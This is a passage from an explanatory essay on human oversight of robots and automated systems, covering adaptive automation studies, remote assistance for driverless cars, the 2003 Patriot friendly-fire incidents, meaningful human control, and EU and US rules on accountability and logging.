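*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) recommends a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but only a moderate level for decisions unless the software is perfectly reliable. It cites a simulated battlefield task by Rovira and others in which software either listed the facts about possible engagements or recommended which to choose. Wrong recommendations made people's decisions much less accurate, while mistakes in the list of facts did not. The harm was greater when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, probably because people checked the better software less, and an operator supervising ten robots has even less time to check.

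Software can also overload operators by prompting them for decisions too often. Cummings and others studied people who supervised a network of different types of unmanned vehicles while an automated planner proposed new plans at one of three rates. According to Porat and colleagues' description of the study, rapid replanning could cause high workload and ultimately made the whole system perform worse.

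This may be because reviewing a new plan takes the operator away from helping robots, even when the plan is only slightly better than the last. If each review takes 10 s, a prompt every two minutes takes up a twelfth of the operator's time, while a prompt every 40 s takes up a quarter. Cummings and others still consider automated planners necessary for one person to control several vehicles, because software plans routes faster than people do. A planner could save the operator time by prompting only when the improvement is worth the interruption.

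### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless cars and trucks mostly let the vehicle decide when to involve a person. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and other companies described their rules in letters to US senator Edward Markey. The table summarises six of these letters.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No |
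| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, and move the car a short distance | Yes, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | No, but a special team can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph |

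Remote staff therefore have much less authority than the operators in the Birmingham experiments. They can't take over whenever they think they would drive better. Even at Tesla, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car's software has to grant them access. They can then drive at up to 10 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo's special team had never used its tool outside training.

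This arrangement lets one person serve many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Human Progress concludes from this ratio that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves. It also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

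Waymo's figures support that conclusion only in part. It provides about 400,000 trips a week, or 34 per hour for each agent on duty. That leaves at most 106 s of an agent's time per trip, so the agents can't be driving the cars remotely. But if each answer took 15 s, a car could still get help seven times on every trip. Measuring how much the cars depend on people would require the number of requests, but all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

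According to Waymo's letter, a car may send a question to a remote agent even if it can confidently proceed, and it usually resolves the question before an agent replies. The car can also reject the agent's advice. After replying, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the average wait for advice is "a matter of seconds".

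Communication delays make up only a small part of that wait. In the senator's report, average one-way delays range from about 0.1 to 0.3 s, with 0.15 s for Waymo's agents in the US and 0.25 s for those in the Philippines. The senator's office worries that a delayed picture could lead to wrong advice, and cites research suggesting that 0.3 s can make remote *driving* dangerous. When a person only advises a car that still does its own braking, the time they need to understand the scene probably matters more than the communication delay.

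Wrong advice has contributed to at least one illegal manoeuvre. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) describes reports of more than 20 Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta passing stopped school buses. The NTSB opened an investigation and, according to the senator's office, found that one car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent before it passed a bus with its stop sign out.

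The case shows a weakness in the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there, but if it requests help because its software can't interpret the scene, it has little basis for rejecting wrong instructions.

It is unclear how often this happens. Motional told the senator that remote staff had not contributed to any crash or near miss. Asked the same question, Aurora only repeated that its staff do not operate the trucks, and Tesla left the question out of its letter.

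Many cars in one city's fleet could also request help within minutes of each other, for example when a power cut darkens the traffic lights. SFist mentions San Francisco's mass power cut of December 2025 as a situation in which Waymo's agents give the cars context. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that malfunctions during power cuts and traffic jams on 4 July have led to public scrutiny of driverless cars in the city.

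Staffing for the average hour would leave a long queue of cars waiting for help in such an emergency, and even a stopped car can do harm. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

People also supervise delivery robots on pavements, on campuses and in hospitals. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the attention-tracking tool Attune, write that a single operator often monitors several robots. They want designers to adjust the robots' behaviour so that one robot doesn't distract the operator while another does something risky. The companies that answered the senator run cars, shuttles and trucks, so their letters don't include staffing ratios for delivery robots.

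### Group settings, requests for help and more operators

An operator can save time by setting one autonomy level for a whole group of robots. At 5 s per choice, a single command for ten robots takes 5 s instead of the 50 s needed to set them separately. But a shared level may not suit every robot. If smoke fills one corridor, the operator has to leave the robot there in autonomy or take autonomy away from all ten, including nine that don't need the change.

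Exceptions for individual robots would solve this, but the operator would have to remember which robots have a different setting. Calhoun and others, cited by Porat and colleagues, found that operators supervising several aircraft performed better when two closely linked tasks had the same level of automation. A delegation interface lets the operator send one plan to several robots and still make exceptions, but in the RoboFlag experiments the flexible interfaces no longer helped once operators had eight robots.

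If robots request help when they need it, the operator doesn't have to keep checking all of them, but this works only for problems a robot can detect. In the tunnel experiment, the robot that turned into a passage it had already explored would not have sent a request, because its software detected no problem. An operator responding to a request may also miss a change elsewhere, as participants did when the status bar flashed.

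Designers can make robots ask earlier, as Waymo's cars do, so that each robot keeps working while its request waits in the queue. However, robots that ask earlier also make more needless requests. In the fan-out example, if each real request came with one needless request that took 5 s to dismiss, the operator would again spend 20 s per robot instead of 15 s and could handle only four robots. The software also needs a rule for ordering the queue, so that a robot that has found a survivor doesn't wait behind one that has found a locked door.

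A second operator shortens the queue but adds a salary and more training. With ten robots and 15 s per intervention, two operators who take five robots each would keep 6.4 robots working on average, compared with 4.0 for one operator. If either operator could help any robot, the average would rise to 6.8, because neither would sit idle while a robot waited for the other. But an operator who doesn't know what a robot was doing needs time to find out. If that added 5 s to each intervention, the shared pool would keep only 5.6 robots working, and separate groups of five would be better.

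Operators also have to coordinate with each other. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally outperformed a single operator controlling the same number of vehicles. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because a team then had to spend time agreeing who would do what.

Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, measured how much the working arrangements matter. Eight pairs worked in a simulated nuclear plant, with one person flying a drone and the other driving a ground robot with an arm. They had to find a radiation source, shut it off with a valve and bring a dummy to safety.

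Pairs who sat together and shared a display finished in 292.8 s on average. When they shared the display but worked in separate places, they took 351.6 s, and their average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 38.2 to 57.7. Pairs who sat together but could see only their own robot's display were slowest, at 385.1 s. No one controlled both robots alone, so the experiment can't show whether adding a second operator helped. But it suggests that a rescue team with two operators should seat them together and let each see the other robot's display.

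## Responsibility and legal requirements for human control

If a rescue robot knocks masonry onto a survivor, someone should be held responsible. That might be the operator, the engineer who wrote the software that changes the robot's level of autonomy, or the manager who gave one operator ten robots to watch. The robot can't compensate the survivor or learn from punishment.

The moral argument for human control rests on the idea that blaming a person for harm is fair only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. If a machine causes harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. To avoid one, the people who will be held responsible for the harm must be able to control the machine.

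This argument requires control and responsibility to go together, but it doesn't show that the operator should choose the level of autonomy. A company can meet the requirement by giving the operator more control or by accepting more of the responsibility itself. If a manufacturer sets the level and takes responsibility for the results, there is no gap between control and responsibility, even though the operator didn't choose the level.

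### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics wanted to rule out systems whose operators are present but have no real influence. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts behind them. One way to check this is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. A well-known image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A rescue robot could have the same flaw. If it learned to slow down in lit rooms because people were always in the lit rooms of its test building, it would drive at full speed towards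 a survivor in the dark.

The reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers as well as the operator's, so a limit on how hard the robot may push can meet the condition even if an impatient operator wants to remove it. A system that meets the condition is not necessarily good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because they have control over it.

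The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and to realise that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements. The condition isn't met if, for example, the programmers know that a robot mistakes dust for solid walls but consider its use the operator's responsibility, while the operator accepts responsibility but doesn't know about the fault.

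A person can also be responsible for a mistake because of an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. An operator who starts a shift without learning what the autonomous mode does may be to blame for a mistake an hour later, even if they could no longer avoid it by then. Blaming the operator is fair only if the designers made it possible to learn what the mode does.

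The two conditions are more useful for finding what went wrong than for certifying that a system is under control. They don't specify how reliably a system must respond to the relevant reasons, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. For example, a fire chief may want the robot to hurry because a roof is about to fall, while the survivor's family wants it to move gently.

### Control when the level can change

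Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, apply these conditions to systems whose level of autonomy can change during the work. They argue that a person's presence isn't enough for meaningful control, because the person may lack information or have no influence over important parts of the system. They propose making the level of autonomy variable and deciding in advance which aspects of it can change, who may change them, when and why.

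A rescue robot's designers might specify that the operator can take over the driving at any time, that the software can take over only if the connection fails, and that the team leader decides whether the robot may drive itself near survivors. If the robot then hits a survivor while driving itself, investigators know to examine the team leader's decision first.

Methnani and colleagues accept that software should sometimes start the transfer of control, for example when the operator is under extreme stress. They also warn that an operator may not respond to a request to take control. Their proposal doesn't specifically favour human-initiative control.

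Methnani and colleagues use the example of a credit card whose customers complained of bias against women and learned only that an algorithm had set their credit limits. They argue that staff who could inspect and take over such decisions would have been able to explain or correct them. This is plausible, but their paper contains no experiment, and their claim that variable autonomy ensures meaningful human control seems too strong. A switch between levels of autonomy helps only if the people who use it understand what each setting will do. In 2003, US Army crews using a weapon with such a switch shot down two friendly aircraft.

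### The Patriot incidents

The weapon was Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. The Army's crews and commanders could choose its level of autonomy. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

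In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. Its logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is heavier and misidentification is more likely, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle every step of an interception. After Patriot's apparent success against them in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army began to trust the mode more than it should have.

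Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq: nine ballistic missiles, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, in the Tornado, and Nathan White, in the F/A-18.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew thought the missile was coming for them and fired on the system's recommendation. The crew made the decision to fire, but Patriot's culture, Hawley reports, emphasised "trusting the system without question", and crews had practised routines rather than judgement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education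 site, stresses that a combination of problems caused the loss.

Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, where they couldn't fire until somebody made them ready. This safeguard led to the loss of the F/A-18. Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

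Patriot failed the tracking condition both times because it responded to radar tracks that looked like missiles, while the crews' reason for firing was to stop real ones. In the second case, it also turned an order to prepare into an attack. The tracing condition explains why this happened, since the people who would have to answer for a launch didn't know the system's limits. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified its targets, but Hawley found that this knowledge never reached the crews' training or procedures.

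The Army should not necessarily have banned the automatic mode, because requiring approval for every step might have let some of the nine ballistic missiles through. A rule that allowed automatic fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because it would have relied on the same classification that failed.

### The moral crumple zone

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted. The board knew by then that the target was an aircraft, and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

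*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which the nearest operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. Operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had acted on misleading information.

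Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how a rule can create a crumple zone. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Under the certification standard that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure alone.

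The idea has limits. Elish discusses a few well-known accidents, so her examples can't show how often operators get too much of the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose manufacturer took the blame for massive overdoses in the 1980s because the technicians couldn't have known about the software fault. And some operators deserve part of the blame, including the distracted one in Uber's test car in Tempe. But that operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, whose decisions had contributed to the crash.

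Letting operators choose the level can make this problem worse. After an accident, an operator who had to use a level fixed by the designer can blame the designer for that choice. If the operator selected autonomy, the choice appears to be theirs, even if the screen showed them no reason to choose differently.

### Does required oversight make flawed systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policy documents on software that helps governments make decisions, such as whom to detain before trial. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

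He objects that people can't do the job these policies give them. They accept wrong advice and overrule good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably prevent this. Police officers in London, for instance, believed a live facial recognition system's matches three times as often as the matches were correct.

Green also objects that oversight reassures the public even when it doesn't work. An agency can buy a poor system, point to the person who may overrule it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that if a system needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

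A robot manufacturer could exploit the same loophole by selling a poorly tested autonomous mode with a stop button and a warning that the operator must remain alert. This is a realistic worry, given the evidence that people lose awareness while a machine works.

How well Green's evidence applies to robots depends on what the operator does. A judge who sees a risk score may never find out whether it was right, whereas a robot operator often sees within seconds that a robot is stuck. In the Birmingham maze, trained operators used this feedback well. But the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was more like the judge, because they had to accept or reject a machine's classification with little to check it against. Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that rely on a person's approval.

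He accepts that better design could help, for example by asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer. A rescue operator could mark shapes that look like survivors before the software shows its own marks. This would take too long for a crew that believes a missile is about to hit it.

### Certifying the machine beforehand

If people judge badly under pressure, they could make the important decisions beforehand. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes this for weapons in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She wants to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification".

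Her evidence is that people who control weapons directly also make terrible mistakes. In 1994, US fighter pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two American helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and stress makes people overlook information.

Under the certification Cummings proposes, a senior decision-maker would approve the target and the conditions for an attack, and testing would have to show that the weapon identifies such targets better than people do. She thinks some cruise missiles already meet this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. But certification doesn't prevent people from choosing the wrong target. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the attack's planners had supplied the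 wrong coordinates. Cummings replies that in such a case it is at least clear who is accountable.

In 2019 she conceded that computer vision was too unreliable to identify moving targets, and so considered human control necessary for the time being. She also wrote that engineers did not know how to test learning systems for situations the systems had never encountered. Certification is hardest in the unpredictable settings where designers would most like to replace the operator's judgement.

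Certification also cannot protect people unless somebody has the power to withhold or restrict a weapon that fails its tests. The Army had test results that revealed Patriot's misclassifications, but it kept using the system without telling its crews about them. Cummings also sees the problem of incentives, and wants to end US weapons manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

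### What the rules require

Laws that require human control rarely require the operator to choose the level of autonomy. The table shows which powers three sets of rules give to the people who oversee a machine.

| Rule | Choosing the level | Approving each action | Stopping the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only the option not to use the system | Not as a general rule | Yes, where appropriate |
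| EU Machinery Regulation, on supervisors of autonomous mobile machines | No | No | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | No | No | Clear procedures for turning functions off |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article does not give them a choice between intermediate levels of autonomy, so a robot that changes its own level or has a single fixed level could comply.

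Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses Green's criticism, because giving an untrained person a stop button would not satisfy the requirement. But the Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to trust the machine, and Green's evidence suggests that awareness will not remove that tendency.

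The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as some safety functions in water and electricity supply, and the later date is for AI in products that come under EU product-safety law. Whether the duties cover a robot depends on its use and the product laws that apply to it. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars and civil aircraft mainly to their own safety laws.

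The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a mobile machine with an autonomous mode to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to danger. The supervisor may use this function only to start or stop the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. A manufacturer can still provide separate controls for teleoperation.

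The Regulation also requires a machine with several operating modes that need different protective measures to have a selector that can be locked in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. This comes closest to a rule about choosing the level of autonomy, but its purpose is to make the choice clear and secure. A company may decide that only a team leader has the key. The Regulation does not cover weapons or machines specially designed for the military or police.

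The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The human judgment may consist of deciding where, when and for how long to activate the weapon.

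If such a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, which must clearly show the weapon's status. A screen showing the Patriot tactical director "automatic: will fire when ready" would have met the status requirement.

The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, which resembles the certification Cummings wants. It exempts some weapons, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases against sudden attacks. That exemption seems to cover Patriot in automatic mode, the system that most clearly needed review, so the directive might not have required one.

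### Making accountability fair

None of these rules guarantees that the right person is held responsible for an accident. To assign responsibility correctly, investigators need to know who changed the robot's level of autonomy, what that person knew, and how much time they had. The log below, from an invented accident, illustrates why they need all three.

| Time | Event | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
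| 14:03:05 | Operator selects autonomy | Radio call |
| 14:03:21 | Robot detects an unstable wall | – |
| 14:03:22 | Software gives the operator control | No safe route |
| 14:03:23 | Robot, still rolling, hits the wall | No joystick input |

The full log shows that the operator had one second to react, much less than drivers in the takeover studies needed on average. This gives investigators reason to examine the engineers' decision to let the software hand over control without first stopping the robot. If the log recorded only who had control at the moment of impact, investigators would be led to the operator instead.

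The log should also contain what the operator's screen showed, any warnings, and any request for a different autonomy level that the robot or a supervisor rejected. Recording a reason must not slow the operator down. An operator who grabs the joystick to avoid a hole can choose a reason from a short menu afterwards, provided the log marks it as a later addition.

Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, propose research on an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor readings, actions and internal status as a flight recorder does. They ask how such a device should record changes in the robot's level of autonomy. EU law already requires some records. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must keep automatic logs, which users must retain for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires that data on safety-related decisions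 be stored for a year for certain machines with self-evolving behaviour. But that data may be used only to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies, so an injured person may never see it.

Reinmund and colleagues also derive 11 guidelines for variable-autonomy robots from a review of 42 papers. One is to match the initiative (who can change the autonomy level) to the context. They treat this as a trade-off between human control, efficiency and consistency, and don't recommend one arrangement for every robot. Another is to allow flexible changes but fix some levels in advance where regulation or safety requires it. For a rescue robot, the team could fix the level for work within reach of a survivor and let the operator choose it in empty corridors. Anyone reading the team's plan would then know which decisions belonged to the team and which to the operator.

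Their guidelines also recommend that designers consider people other than the operator. The studies they reviewed covered only operators, mostly students or members of the research team. A survivor under the rubble has no controls and never agreed to the robot's settings, but bears the worst consequences of a bad one. Designers could at least ask former patients or disaster survivors how a robot should behave when it touches someone. The guidelines also recommend a formal assessment of ethical risks and warn that data used to trigger a change of level can invade people's privacy. An operator whose heart rate is logged may reasonably ask whether a manager can use it to assess their performance.

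Training has to include the system's known failures. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, called for exercises with confusing situations and surprises. A rescue team could do the same by secretly adding noise to a robot's laser during practice. If a manufacturer learns of a fault later, operators need to hear about it before their next shift.

Operators also need the authority to refuse a setting. Suppose a manager orders an operator to switch all ten robots to autonomy in a smoke-filled building, and the operator believes that the robots can't detect people there. If the operator would lose their job for refusing, they have no real power to choose the level. A fair procedure would let the operator refuse without a penalty. The manager could overrule the refusal, but the log would then include the manager's name beside the setting and the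 operator's reason for objecting.
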